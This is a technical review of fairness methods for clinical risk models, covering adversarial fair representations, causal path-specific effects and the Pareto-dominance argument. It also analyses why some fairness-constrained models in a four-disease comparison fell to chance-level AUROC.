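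Demographic parity also allows a high AUROC if the developer may use group membership at prediction time. The developer can replace each patient's score with its percentile within the patient's own group. Apart from ties, both groups then have the same distribution of scores, so parity holds at every threshold. The order of patients within each group does not change, so neither does the AUROC within each group. The overall AUROC can fall, because patients from different groups are now ranked against each other by percentile instead of risk. For a perfect model and two equally sized groups with base rates of 20 and 10 percent, it falls from 1.0 to 0.99. A less accurate model may lose more, especially if much of its overall AUROC came from the difference between the groups.

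Xu and Strohmer (2023), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, built an encoder that transforms data so that ordinary training approximates the predictions with the smallest squared error for a chosen level of disparity between groups. Under demographic parity, which allows no disparity, those predictions come from moving every group's distribution of predictions to a common average distribution. In their admissions example, a college would accept the same percentage of top scorers from each racial group. If some disparity is allowed, the distributions move only part of the way.

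### Training against an adversary

Later researchers mostly replaced the prototypes with neural networks. One network encodes the record, a second predicts the outcome from the encoding, and a third, the adversary, tries to predict the patient's group from it. The encoder and the predictor train to minimize

prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

while the adversary trains to reduce its own loss. The encoder gains by keeping what predicts the outcome and removing whatever helps the adversary. As in penalty training, the developer chooses λ.

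Zhao and Gordon tested this method on the income data, where 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women earned at least $50,000 a year.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Gap between men and women in share predicted to earn $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

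A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and raised the error by 0.9 percentage points. Increasing the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. Most of the accuracy lost at the highest weight was therefore due to the choice of weight, since a weight of 5 achieved nearly the same gap with a much smaller increase in error. Even at a weight of 50, the model was more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which would be wrong about 25 percent of the time.

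An adversary that sees all patients together pushes the model toward demographic parity. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) showed how to choose adversarial objectives that correspond to equalized odds or equal opportunity instead. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) used two adversaries, one for people with the outcome and one for those without it. If neither can detect the group, any yes-or-no model built on the encoding satisfies equalized odds. The lower bound then drops to zero, because equalized odds allows flag rates to differ along with base rates.

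Zhao and colleagues also gave equal weight in training to errors on people with the outcome and errors on people without it. On a dataset with balanced outcomes, their method gave a better trade-off than other fair representations. Outcomes in most disease prediction are far from balanced. On an imbalanced dataset, theirs was the only method to give both groups similar error rates, but it lost accuracy.

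### Results on hospital stays

Zemel and colleagues tested the prototype method on insurance data on 147,473 patients, with 1,157 input variables, from the Heritage Health Prize, a public prediction contest. They predicted whether a patient would spend any days in the hospital in a given year and compared patients over 65 with everyone else. The method reduced the gap in average predictions between the two groups to a very low level, with accuracy they describe as "fairly high". It did better overall than a fairness-adjusted naive Bayes classifier and a logistic regression with a fairness penalty.

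The paper shows these results only as bar charts. It measures accuracy as one minus the average absolute difference between prediction and outcome, which is a poor guide to how well a model ranks patients. Grouping by age is also awkward, because older people do go to the hospital more often.

Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025), in *Learning Representational Disparities*, compared the prototype method with their own on the same dataset. Their neural network first learns to imitate the recorded decisions, then adds a small correction that reduces the gap between groups in a later outcome. The dataset contains no later outcome, so they treated the hospital stay as the decision and simulated an outcome that depended on it.

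In the simplest of the five scenarios, the simulated outcome is identical to the hospital stay, so the "outcome disparity" column shows the gap between age groups in predicted stays. The prototype method left a gap of 0.002 and the newer method a gap of 0.003. The methods differed widely in the "accuracy" column, which shows how well the predictions agree with the recorded stays. The prototype method scored 0.690 and the newer method 0.846.

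Both methods came close to demographic parity, so the criterion alone cannot explain the difference, which probably comes from the prototype method itself or its tuning. But the result does not show that the newer method ranks patients well. If about 15 percent of patients had a hospital stay, a model that predicted no stay for anyone would have an accuracy of about 0.85 and no gap between groups. The newer method's developers also ran the comparison themselves. They checked their version of the prototype method against earlier results for the credit and income datasets but not for the health data.

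The other four scenarios are less informative about prediction. In three of them, the simulated outcome depends on age in a way that leaves a disparity even if predicted stays are equal, and in the fourth the two disparities cancel out from the start. The prototype method was not designed to handle these cases, and its remaining gaps, between 0.025 and 0.078, nearly match those built into the simulation. The newer method's accuracy of 0.561 in the fourth scenario is puzzling because the method made almost no correction there. If that figure measured agreement with the same recorded stays, it should have been at least as high as the 0.846 that the method achieved with a correction.

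Ravishankar and colleagues also examined how the methods changed individual predictions. Their own method mostly moved one group's probabilities toward the other's. Within the same group, the prototype method raised many people's probabilities substantially and lowered many others'. These opposite changes are hard to reconcile with the claim of individual fairness, although some could reflect real differences between patients.

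### When hiding the group can improve predictions

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, asked whether a fair representation can ever make a medical model more accurate. They divided the input into features that the disease causes and features that the sensitive attribute causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, the lesion is the first kind and the surrounding skin color is the second. They called a dataset unbiased if skin color adds nothing to the prediction once the model has the lesion.

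They then defined a fair representation as effective if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have used, and harmless if it keeps everything in the input that helps predict the outcome in the test data. They proved that no representation can be both when the training and test data come from the same distribution. An ideally trained ordinary model uses group information only if it helps predict the outcome. Information that helps in training also helps in testing, so removing it discards something useful for prediction.

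The proof assumes unlimited data, so a constraint might still help a little in a small sample by keeping the model from fitting noise. The proof also doesn't estimate the size of the loss. It does apply when researchers test a model on records set aside from the same source, which is how clinical models are usually tested and how the four-disease comparison was done. In such a test, a fair representation can be expected to match the baseline at best.

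Jones and colleagues tested the theory with 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. They used two adversarial methods, one of them conditional on the outcome. When the training and test images came from the same source, the standard adversarial method was no more accurate than ordinary training in either group, for all 11 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. Accuracy fell most where the group was hard to recognize from the image, likely because the features revealing the group were entangled with those revealing the disease, so the encoder removed both.

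They next introduced a bias into the training images of one group and tested on unaltered images. The fair representation improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when the bias affected how the disease appeared in the images and the group was easy to recognize. It gave little benefit when they changed the group's base rate or corrupted its labels, and it often did harm. These were artificial biases in images, so the results may not apply exactly to health records, but corrupted labels closely resemble missed diagnoses. A hospital whose doctors have overlooked heart attacks in women would probably gain little by hiding sex from the model, because the overlooked patients would still be labeled healthy in the training data.

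## How causal interventions work and what they cost

Unlike equalized odds and fair representations, causal methods separate the difference between groups into parts that follow different causal paths, and remove only the parts people judge unfair.

### The standard fairness model

A health record can contain thousands of variables, and nobody can reliably say how each one affects the others. The standard fairness model avoids this problem by sorting variables into four clusters, so the developer only has to decide how the clusters are related. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) set out the general version in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, and Kashyap and colleagues adapted it to health records.

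| Cluster | Role in the diagram | Contents in the health-record version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute (G) | May affect the mediators and the outcome | Gender for heart attack and lupus, race for type 2 diabetes and schizophrenia |
| Confounders (Z) | Vary with the attribute but are not effects of it; may affect the mediators and the outcome | Other demographic variables, illnesses already known at the start of a visit, frequency of care |
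| Mediators (W) | May be effects of the attribute; may affect the outcome | The clinical record: diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests |
| Outcome (Y) | May be an effect of all the others | The recorded diagnosis |

The attribute can therefore affect the diagnosis directly or through the clinical record. The attribute and the diagnosis can also be associated through the confounders. Kashyap and colleagues included frequency of care because it partly reflects social conditions that the record omits, such as access to care and trust in doctors.

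### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Let women be group 0 and men group 1. Write Y₁ for the diagnosis a patient would receive as a man with the clinical record he would then have, and Y₀ for the same patient as a woman. Write Y₁,W₀ for the diagnosis the patient would receive as a man with the record he would have had as a woman. The three effects are

Direct effect = P(Y₁,W₀ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)

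Indirect effect = P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₁,W₀ = 1)

Spurious effect = [P(Y = 1 | G = 1) − P(Y₁ = 1)] − [P(Y = 1 | G = 0) − P(Y₀ = 1)]

They add up to the observed difference in diagnosis rates between men and women.

The direct effect is the change from switching the attribute while keeping the record the same. For lupus, an autoimmune disease, Kashyap and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed men less often than women with identical symptoms. The indirect effect comes from differences in the record. For example, men's heart attacks more often produce the symptoms that clinicians expect. The spurious effect comes from the confounders, as when one group sees doctors less often and so has fewer chances to be diagnosed.

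Nobody observes the same patient as both a man and a woman, so researchers estimate these quantities from different patients. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018), in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, give the standard formula:

P(Y_g,W_g′ = 1) = Σ_z Σ_w P(Y = 1 | g, w, z) P(w | g′, z) P(z)

It combines the diagnosis rates of group g with the records of group g′, among patients with the same confounders.

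Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of men and women, and 40 percent of the men and 60 percent of the women visit often. Chest pain appears in the records of 60 percent of men who visit often and 40 percent of men who visit rarely, compared with 40 and 20 percent for women. The chance of a heart attack diagnosis is 2 percent, plus 4 percentage points for recorded chest pain, 1 for being male and 1 for visiting often.

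| Situation | Diagnosis rate |
|---|---|
| Men, as observed | 5.32% |
| Women, as observed | 3.88% |
| All patients as men, with men's records | 5.50% |
| All patients as men, with women's records | 4.70% |
| All patients as women, with women's records | 3.70% |

The direct effect is 1.00 point and the indirect effect is 0.80. The spurious effect is −0.36, because men visit less often. The three effects add up to the observed gap of 1.44 points.

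Kashyap and colleagues, like Plečko and Bareinboim, define the indirect effect by subtracting its two terms in the opposite order from the definition used here, which reverses its sign. Kashyap and colleagues' tables nevertheless add the direct and indirect effects, as in the definition used here. Their interpretation of the heart attack result is consistent with the tables, but their interpretations for the other three diseases are consistent with the reversed sign. The sizes of their indirect effects are therefore more reliable than the signs.

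Kashyap and colleagues treat a direct effect of the attribute as a sign of discrimination, but that effect also includes any influence that runs through factors missing from the record. Clinical records rarely include poverty, for example. If poverty makes diabetes more common among Black patients than among white patients with similar records, removing the direct effect would hide a real risk.

To measure the effects in a model, researchers replace the diagnosis with the model's flag. In the heart attack task, the direct effect rose from 0.003 in the diagnoses to 0.073 in the baseline model's flags, and the indirect effect rose from 0.008 to 0.153. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the model adds bias against women. Part of the increase, however, arises because flags are much more common than diagnoses, so gaps in flag rates can be much larger than gaps in diagnosis rates. The two effects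 on flags add up to 0.226, so the model would flag at least 22.6 percent of patients if all were men, while only about 1 percent of patients receive the diagnosis.

### Path-specific in-processing

Plečko and Bareinboim's method adds a penalty during training, like the equalized-odds penalty but aimed at causal effects. Training minimizes

average prediction loss + λ × Σ (effect on the prediction − target)²

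The developer first decides which paths are unfair. The target effect is zero for an unfair path. For an acceptable path, it is the effect found in the recorded outcomes, which prevents the model from exaggerating an accepted difference. The sum has four terms because the method constrains the spurious effect separately in each group.

At each step, the training program scores patients as recorded and again with the attribute switched. It uses these scores to estimate the effects, then adjusts the model to bring those effects closer to their targets without losing too much accuracy.

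Plečko and Bareinboim choose λ by repeatedly halving a range. They train a model with λ at the midpoint and test on separate data whether each effect differs significantly from its target. If any does, they continue in the upper half of the range; otherwise, they continue in the lower half. The procedure looks for the smallest λ that passes, which should limit the loss of accuracy. But in a small dataset the test can miss real differences, so a model can pass even when its effects are off target.

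Kashyap and colleagues instead tried values of λ from 0.1 to 100, penalizing a single effect in some models and all three in others. Their schizophrenia results show why the other paths need targets too. Penalizing only the indirect effect did not reduce it, and the direct effect was 0.177, compared with 0.120 in the baseline model.

### Causally fair resampling

Nabi and colleagues change the distribution from which the model learns. They imagine a "fair world" that resembles the real one as closely as possible, except that the sensitive attribute has no effect along unfair paths. Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers or the public decide which paths are unfair. In their example, a child-abuse hotline must decide which calls to investigate. Race should not affect the decision directly, but it may be acceptable for race to affect it through behavior that predicts abuse.

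The developer fits a statistical model of how the attribute, the record and the outcome vary together. As in ordinary fitting, the developer chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, but considers only parameters for which the unfair effects are zero or within a chosen tolerance of zero.

New patients pose a difficulty because their records come from the real world. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes one solution, mapping each new case to the fair world before making a prediction. Another is to average the prediction over the variables whose distributions the developer has changed, so that the patient's own values of those variables don't affect it.

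Kashyap and colleagues estimated the effects by giving more weight to patients whose group is unusual for people with their characteristics. They then learned fair distributions of the attribute and mediators and averaged predictions over them. This method can block the direct effect alone or the direct and indirect effects together, but not the spurious effect.

Averaging over the whole clinical record would leave very little to predict with. For heart attacks, only race and visit frequency would distinguish one patient from another. Predictions that ignored the patient's own record would also have an indirect effect of zero. But the method's AUROC for heart attack was 0.809, close to the baseline's 0.812, and its indirect effect was 0.107, so the implementation probably uses much more of the individual record than the description suggests.

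### The assumptions behind the estimates

The formula for the effects assumes that, once the analyst accounts for the confounders, no unmeasured factor affects any two of the attribute, the record and the diagnosis. Smoking could violate this assumption if the record captures it poorly, since it leads to both heart attacks and other recorded illnesses.

The data must also contain comparable patients from both groups. If the 768 numbers that summarize a clinical history almost always reveal a patient's sex, few men will have records like women's, and the model will have to extrapolate to predict outcomes for such men.

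The choice of confounders also matters. For heart attacks, Kashyap and colleagues used race and visit frequency but not age. If men and women with heart disease differ in age and the clinical record reflects this, the calculation will count the age difference as an indirect effect of sex.

Visit frequency is the weakest part of the diagram. It is at best a rough measure of social conditions, so some confounding will remain after adjusting for it. The sensitive attribute may also affect visit frequency, but the standard fairness model does not allow the sensitive attribute to cause a confounder. Women may visit more often because of pregnancy, and Black patients may visit less often because of past discrimination. In the clinic example, if sex itself caused the difference in visits, the −0.36 points would belong to the indirect effect, which would fall from 0.80 to 0.44. A developer who had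 decided to remove only indirect effects would then remove the wrong amount. Illness can also cause visits, in which case adjusting for them hides part of what the model should detect.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) note in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that researchers must also specify what it would mean to change a person's race. Sometimes they can study a change in how a decision-maker perceives race, for example by altering the name on a job application, but there is no similarly simple way to alter an entire clinical history.

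### Errors in estimating the effects

Even with a correct diagram, the effects are hard to estimate from so many variables. Kashyap and colleagues measured the estimation errors on synthetic data, where they knew the true effects. They simulated each arrow in the diagram with a small neural network and generated between 10,000 and 100,000 patients, each with 750 to 1,750 mediators.

They used doubly robust estimators, which combine a model of the outcome with a model of group membership and give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. Even so, with 750 mediators and 100,000 patients, the estimated indirect effect was off by 53 percent on average, and the direct effect by 32 percent.

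Kashyap and colleagues then kept only the 20 percent of mediators that mattered most for predicting the outcome. To find them, they shuffled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Keeping only these mediators reduced the average error to 18 percent for the indirect effect and 11 percent for the direct effect.

| Mediators | Patients | Indirect-effect error, all mediators | Indirect-effect error, top fifth |
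|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 10,000 | 124% | 78% |
| 750 | 100,000 | 53% | 18% |
| 1,250 | 10,000 | 121% | 65% |
| 1,250 | 100,000 | 30% | 93% |
| 1,750 | 100,000 | 51% | 12% |

Variable selection made the estimates much worse with 1,250 mediators and at least 50,000 patients. The error stayed between 84 and 94 percent as the sample grew, so a shortage of data did not cause it. Selection probably discarded variables that carried much of the indirect effect. This can happen when several variables contain the same information, because shuffling any one of them barely reduces the model's accuracy.

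A developer with real data cannot tell which of these cases applies. Kashyap and colleagues compute confidence intervals for the real effects by resampling patients, so the intervals would not reflect this kind of error. Large effects, such as the baseline model's indirect effect of 0.153 for heart attacks, are probably still meaningful, but small differences between methods may not be.

### What removing each effect costs

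In *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, Nabi and Benkeser (2024) derived formulas for the most accurate predictions that satisfy a causal constraint. The formulas adjust the best unconstrained predictions.

The adjustment is simple for squared error and a single constraint. An average effect is a weighted average of the predictions f, so it can be written as E[c × f], where the weight c depends on the patient's characteristics. If the best unconstrained predictions f₀ have an effect of θ, the best predictions with no effect are

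f = f₀ − (θ / E[c²]) × c

and the average squared error rises by θ² / E[c²].

If men and women are equal in number and have the same mix of records and confounders, the weight c for the direct effect θ is 2 for men and −2 for women. The adjustment then subtracts θ/2 from every man's predicted risk and adds θ/2 to every woman's, which raises the squared error by θ²/4. For a direct effect of 1 percentage point, the increase is 0.000025. The heart attack models in Jeanselme and colleagues' study had a mean squared error of about 0.011, so their error would rise by about 0.2 percent. The ranking of patients within each sex would not change.

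Removing an indirect effect can cost far more, as a linear example from Plečko and Bareinboim shows. Half the people belong to each group, with G equal to 0 or 1. There is one mediator, W = βG + noise, and the outcome is Y = αG + γW + noise. Let α = 1, β = 1 and γ = 2, and let the noise in W have a variance of 1. Removing only the direct effect raises the squared error by α²/4, or 0.25. To remove both effects, a linear model has to ignore W completely, which raises the error by

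(α + βγ)²/4 + γ² × 1 = 2.25 + 4 = 6.25

These figures are for models with a constant term, which the original example leaves out. Most of the loss, 4 of the 6.25, comes from differences among people in the same group. The model had to give up this information because it was in the same variable as the group difference. A clinical record contains many variables, so a model can keep the combinations of them that have the same distribution in both groups. How much accuracy it loses depends on how much of the predictive information is in the combinations it has to drop.

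Plečko and Bareinboim define the path-specific excess loss of an effect as the increase in loss from removing it. To measure it, they train eight models, one for each possible set of removed effects, from none to all three. They then subtract the loss of a model that keeps the effect from the loss of an otherwise similar model that removes it.

The excess loss from removing an effect depends on which effects the developer has already removed. If the direct and indirect effects cancel out in the data, for example, removing one of them can increase the loss more than removing both. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average each effect's excess loss over all six orders in which a developer could remove the three effects. The three averages add up to the total excess loss. They also calculate how much removing each effect narrows the gap between groups per unit of excess loss.

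They applied the method to three datasets, none of them medical.

| Dataset and prediction | Sensitive attribute | Excess loss from each effect |
|---|---|---|
| US Census, salary | Gender | Largest for the indirect effect, smaller for the direct and spurious effects |
| COMPAS, reoffending within two years | Race | Indirect about 12% of AUROC, spurious 6%, direct negligible |
| UCI Credit, missed payment | Gender | Indirect about 5% of AUROC, others indistinguishable from zero |

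Removing the indirect effect lowered AUROC the most in all three datasets. In the COMPAS data, from Florida courts, removing all three effects lowered AUROC by about 18 percent. That is a severe loss, since a model that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. In the census data, removing the direct effect narrowed the gap the most relative to the AUROC lost.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude from a causal analysis that there is almost always a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. A fairness constraint, like a fair representation, cannot make the best possible predictor more accurate, but it can help a trained model that has fitted noise. In the four-disease comparison, causally fair resampling had a higher AUROC than the baseline on the lupus task, perhaps for this reason.

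### The Pareto-dominance theorem

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection by asking whether anyone should want a causally fair policy for allocating a scarce resource. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if decision-makers would all prefer the same feasible alternative. These decision-makers may disagree about how much extra weight to give a disadvantaged group, but they agree on who within each group would benefit most.

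The main theorem in "Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences" covers several causal definitions of fairness, including path-specific fairness. For almost every distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes, any policy that satisfies one of these definitions is strongly Pareto dominated. This is because an efficient policy must select the people above a threshold in each group. The budget and one fairness condition are enough to fix the thresholds, so any further condition could hold only by coincidence.

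In its strict form, path-specific fairness can require selecting people by lottery. Each person's chance of selection must equal the average chance over all the records that person might have had in the other group. For the person with the highest chance, this is possible only if all those records have the same high chance. If every record is possible for everyone, the whole population must therefore have the same chance.

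Suppose a clinic has 200 places in a heart attack prevention program for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the average risk is 2 percent. A lottery would give about 100 places to women and reach about 4 future cases. Giving the places to the 110 women and 90 men at highest risk, whose average risk is 8 percent, would reach 16 cases and serve more women. Nilforoshan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of college admissions with 100,000 applicants. Every causally fair policy they tested produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than some available alternative.

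The theorem gives no reason to prefer equalized odds, because Nilforoshan and colleagues proved a similar result for its ordinary, non-causal form.

Defenders of causal fairness can reply that the theorem applies to decisions under a budget, while a clinical model estimates risk. A clinic could use a causally fair score and still set its thresholds according to need. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the loss is, and a policy can be dominated by a tiny margin.

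The lottery result also requires fairness for every complete set of characteristics, while path-specific in-processing constrains only averages over all patients. Even the main theorem, as applied to path-specific fairness, assumes that the condition holds separately for at least two kinds of patient. With one average constraint and a budget, a developer may still find efficient thresholds for two groups, though constraining all three effects leaves less room to do so.

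Defenders of causal constraints can also question the measure of benefit, which the theorem takes as given. If the recorded diagnoses are biased, a policy that looks better according to them may be worse for patients. Some people also object to discrimination along certain causal paths whatever the consequences, and showing that a policy has better outcomes does not answer their objection. These replies weaken the case against causal constraints on risk models, but developers still need to check what happens to patients when a clinic acts on the predictions.

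### A causal form of equalized odds

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) combines equalized odds with causal reasoning. Its criterion, individual equalized counterfactual odds, compares each patient with a counterfactual version of that patient in another group. If both versions would have the same outcome, the model must give both the same prediction. Ordinary equalized odds requires only that error rates match on average, so it permits unequal treatment of individuals.

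Pfohl and colleagues created the counterfactual patients by training a neural network to compress each record into a set of hidden characteristics unrelated to the sensitive attribute. The network then generated a new record and outcome from the same characteristics and a different value of that attribute. The researchers trained the prediction model on both the real and the generated patients, with a penalty for differences between its predictions for each real patient and their generated counterpart.

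They tested the method on 129,633 patients admitted to Stanford's hospital, predicting which would stay at least seven days and which would die there. The table shows the results with race and ethnicity as the sensitive attribute.

| Penalty weight | AUROC, long stay | AUROC, death | Average penalty before weighting, death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 0.851 | 0.893 | – |
| 0 | 0.843 | 0.859 | 0.0929 |
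| 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.856 | 0.0189 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.0046 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.800 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.800 | 0.000001 |

The method lowered AUROC by less than 0.01 at every weight when predicting long stays, which 20 percent of patients had. It lowered AUROC by up to 0.093 when predicting deaths, which occurred in 2.3 percent. More than a third of that 0.093 loss was present at a weight of zero, so that part came from other changes to the training, such as the use of generated patients. Raising the weight to 0.01 removed about 80 percent of the measured unfairness and lowered AUROC by only another 0.003.

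All these models still performed far better than chance, even at the highest weight. But the method measures fairness only against patients that its own network generated. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge they cannot guarantee that the network has found the true causal effects, so a model that looks fair by this test could still be unfair to real patients.

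## Why several models fell to chance level

A fairness intervention can lower accuracy because the criterion rules out the best models, because the algorithm misses the best model that the criterion allows, or because researchers chose poor settings for the algorithm. Let A₀ be the baseline model's AUROC, A_c the highest AUROC of any model that satisfies the criterion, A_m the highest that the chosen algorithm can reach, and A the AUROC that researchers report. Then

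A₀ − A = (A₀ − A_c) + (A_c − A_m) + (A_m − A)

The three brackets are the losses from the criterion, the algorithm and the tuning. In Kashyap and colleagues' four-disease comparison, the total loss for equalized odds was 0.231 on diabetes (from 0.723 to 0.492) and 0.328 on schizophrenia (from 0.759 to 0.431). They report only totals, but other results in their tables limit how much of the loss the criterion can explain.

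### The constant-score solution

A model that gives every patient the same score satisfies equalized odds and demographic parity, because at any threshold it flags everyone or nobody. Its direct, indirect and spurious effects are also zero, because each is a difference between average flag rates, and those rates are identical.

Hardt and colleagues call such a predictor trivial and point out that one always exists. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) likewise notes that flagging everyone or flagging nobody minimizes a penalty for demographic parity, whatever the patients' true risks.

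A penalty can flatten the scores without destroying the ranking. Take a useful model f and shrink its predictions toward the base rate c:

f_α = c + α(f − c)

With α = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 between the groups' mean scores falls to 0.001, but the patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. The AUROC drops to 0.5 only when α reaches zero.

Whether training goes all the way to zero depends on the shape of the penalty. Let V be the gap in the full model and g the rate at which the prediction loss falls as α rises from zero. For small α, the total loss changes by about

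−gα + λVα for a penalty on the absolute gap

−gα + λV²α² for a penalty on the squared gap

With an absolute gap penalty, the constant is better than every shrunken version of f once λ exceeds g/V. With a squared gap penalty, the best α is about g/(2λV²), which is small when λ is large but never zero. A strong squared penalty can therefore flatten the scores, but it does not reduce their ranking to chance level unless training stops too early or the remaining differences are lost to rounding. Kashyap and colleagues do not say which form of the penalty they used for equalized odds.

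### Fair representations

On lupus and diabetes, the fair representations had an AUROC of 0.500, with a confidence interval from 0.500 to 0.500. The most likely explanation is that the models gave every patient the same score. An interval with no width implies that practically all patients had tied scores, since the AUROC of random scores would vary from one resample of patients to the next, as it did for the equalized-odds model on diabetes (0.470 to 0.511). The estimated causal effects were also zero to three decimal places. Rerunning the study's public code and printing the spread of the scores could confirm this explanation.

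Demographic parity, the criterion behind the prototype method, did not require models to fall to chance level. The direct, indirect and spurious effects add up to the difference in flag rates between the two groups, so their sum in the tables shows roughly how close each model came to parity at its chosen threshold. The comparison below is between the prototype method and a version of path-specific in-processing that penalized all three effects.

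| Disease | Method | Estimated gap in flag rates (percentage points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus | Fair representation | 0.0 | 0.500 |
| Lupus | Path-specific in-processing | 0.5 | 0.654 |
| Diabetes | Fair representation | 0.0 | 0.500 |
| Diabetes | Path-specific in-processing | 0.0 | 0.689 |
| Schizophrenia | Fair representation | 1.5 | 0.515 |
| Schizophrenia | Path-specific in-processing | 1.4 | 0.739 |

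For schizophrenia, the two methods left nearly the same gap, but their AUROCs differed by 0.224. The comparison is not exact, because parity at one threshold is a weaker requirement than parity at all thresholds. Still, most of the AUROC loss must come from the prototype method or its settings.

Kashyap and colleagues list the penalty weights and feature counts they tried, but they do not report settings for the prototype method or name the software they used. AIF360, a widely used open-source fairness toolkit, defaults to five prototypes, with a weight of 50 on parity and 1 on prediction. The highest parity weight that Zemel and colleagues tried was 10.

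Such a default could easily cause a collapse when the outcome is rare. At a base rate of 1.7 percent, predicting 1.7 percent for everyone gives an average log loss of 0.086. If the software averages the prediction loss over patients, a parity term of 0.0017 with a weight of 50 adds about the same amount to the total loss. Leaving aside the reconstruction term, a perfect model with a larger parity term would then have a higher total loss than the constant prediction. Zemel and colleagues' encoder left gaps between groups of up to 0.0027 in the use of a single prototype.

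The evaluation could also have produced the ties. If the researchers converted the predictions into yes-or-no labels at a 50 percent threshold before calculating the AUROC, they would have labeled almost nobody positive for a rare disease. The encoding might then have kept useful information that the AUROC did not measure.

Better tuning might not have fully solved the problem. Cruz and Hardt tried 50 random settings of the method's AIF360 version for each type of prediction model trained on its output. The method reached high levels of fairness on their census tasks, but accuracy fell steeply.

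### An AUROC below 0.5

The equalized-odds model for schizophrenia had an AUROC of 0.431 (interval 0.417 to 0.443). It ranked patients in the wrong order more often than in the right one, and chance variation among the test patients is unlikely to explain this.

Equalized odds cannot require an AUROC as low as 0.431. Reversing the scores, so that the patient with the highest score gets the lowest, raises the AUROC to 1 − 0.431 = 0.569. Reversal also changes a true positive rate of t to 1 − t in every group, so the gap between groups stays the same size, as does the gap in false positive rates. Each causal effect changes sign but not size. The reversed model is therefore exactly as fair by these measures and ranks patients better. Hardt and colleagues include reversed predictions among the options for adjusting a trained model.

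At least 0.138 of the 0.328 lost on schizophrenia was therefore unnecessary. The unnecessary loss is probably much larger, since reversing a failed model is a crude way to satisfy equalized odds. If the baseline model is better than chance in both groups, a developer who is allowed to use race at prediction time can satisfy equalized odds with a model that still performs above chance. This follows from the argument about the lowest ROC curve.

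A nearly constant score could explain the wrong order. In AUROC, a score difference of 0.0001 between two patients counts as much as a difference of 0.5. If the penalty removed almost all the variation in scores, whatever remained would determine the ranking, which could be either correct or reversed. Cross-entropy, the log loss used in training, barely changes when nearly equal scores swap places, so it would not reveal the wrong order. Training the model again from a different random start might give an AUROC above 0.5. The interval does not account for this possibility if it comes from resampling patients, as the study's other intervals do.

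### What the calibration column suggests

Kashyap and colleagues do not define the "calibration" column in their results tables, but it behaves like a Brier score. For schizophrenia, the equalized-odds model and the fair representation both have a value of 0.071 with identical intervals, while the baseline model has 0.065. If about 7.7 percent of patients had the outcome, predicting 7.7 percent for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.071. Two models that predicted nearly the same risk for everyone would then tie, and a useful model would score slightly lower, as in the table. If the column were an average calibration error, predicting the base rate for everyone would give a value close to zero.

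If the column does contain Brier scores, the baseline models' values of 0.253 for lupus and 0.388 for diabetes imply typical predictions of about 50 and 62 percent, because almost none of these patients develop the disease and the Brier score is therefore close to the average squared prediction. The fair representations' values of 0.001 and 0.017 suggest that the real base rates are about 0.1 and 1.7 percent. Even if the column contains average calibration errors, the baseline predictions are far too high.

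Inflated predictions do not affect the AUROC, but they suggest that training did not minimize ordinary cross-entropy. The researchers may have given cases extra weight, or training may have stopped early. The equalized-odds model for diabetes has a value of 0.382, so its predictions were also around 62 percent. Predicting 62 percent for everyone gives a log loss of about 0.96, compared with 0.086 for predicting 1.7 percent. Because both satisfy equalized odds perfectly, minimizing cross-entropy plus a fairness penalty would never lead to predicting 62 percent instead of 1.7 percent.

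The lupus baseline is also a doubtful reference point because removing race and gender from its inputs raised the AUROC from 0.625 to 0.726. A well-fitted model should gain little from losing two of its nearly 800 inputs, so much of this difference probably reflects unstable training or the small number of lupus cases. AUROC changes of 0.1 on this task are therefore weak evidence about fairness methods.

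### Penalty weights and model selection

For equalized odds, Kashyap and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 100, the same range they used for path-specific in-processing. In the earlier example of a disease with a base rate of 1 percent, a weight just above 0.1 was enough to favor a constant score. Pfohl and colleagues started at 0.001, but their weights are not directly comparable because they calculated the penalty from the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. On that scale, the difference between risks of 1 and 2 percent is as large as the difference between 10 and 20 percent, so the penalty does not shrink as the outcome becomes rarer.

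The rarity of the outcome cannot be the whole explanation. Lupus was by far the rarest of the three outcomes in the table above, but the equalized-odds penalty lowered its AUROC only slightly, from 0.625 at baseline to 0.618. Schizophrenia was the most common and had the worst result. If training gave cases extra weight, the prediction loss would have been much larger relative to the penalty, which could explain the lupus result.

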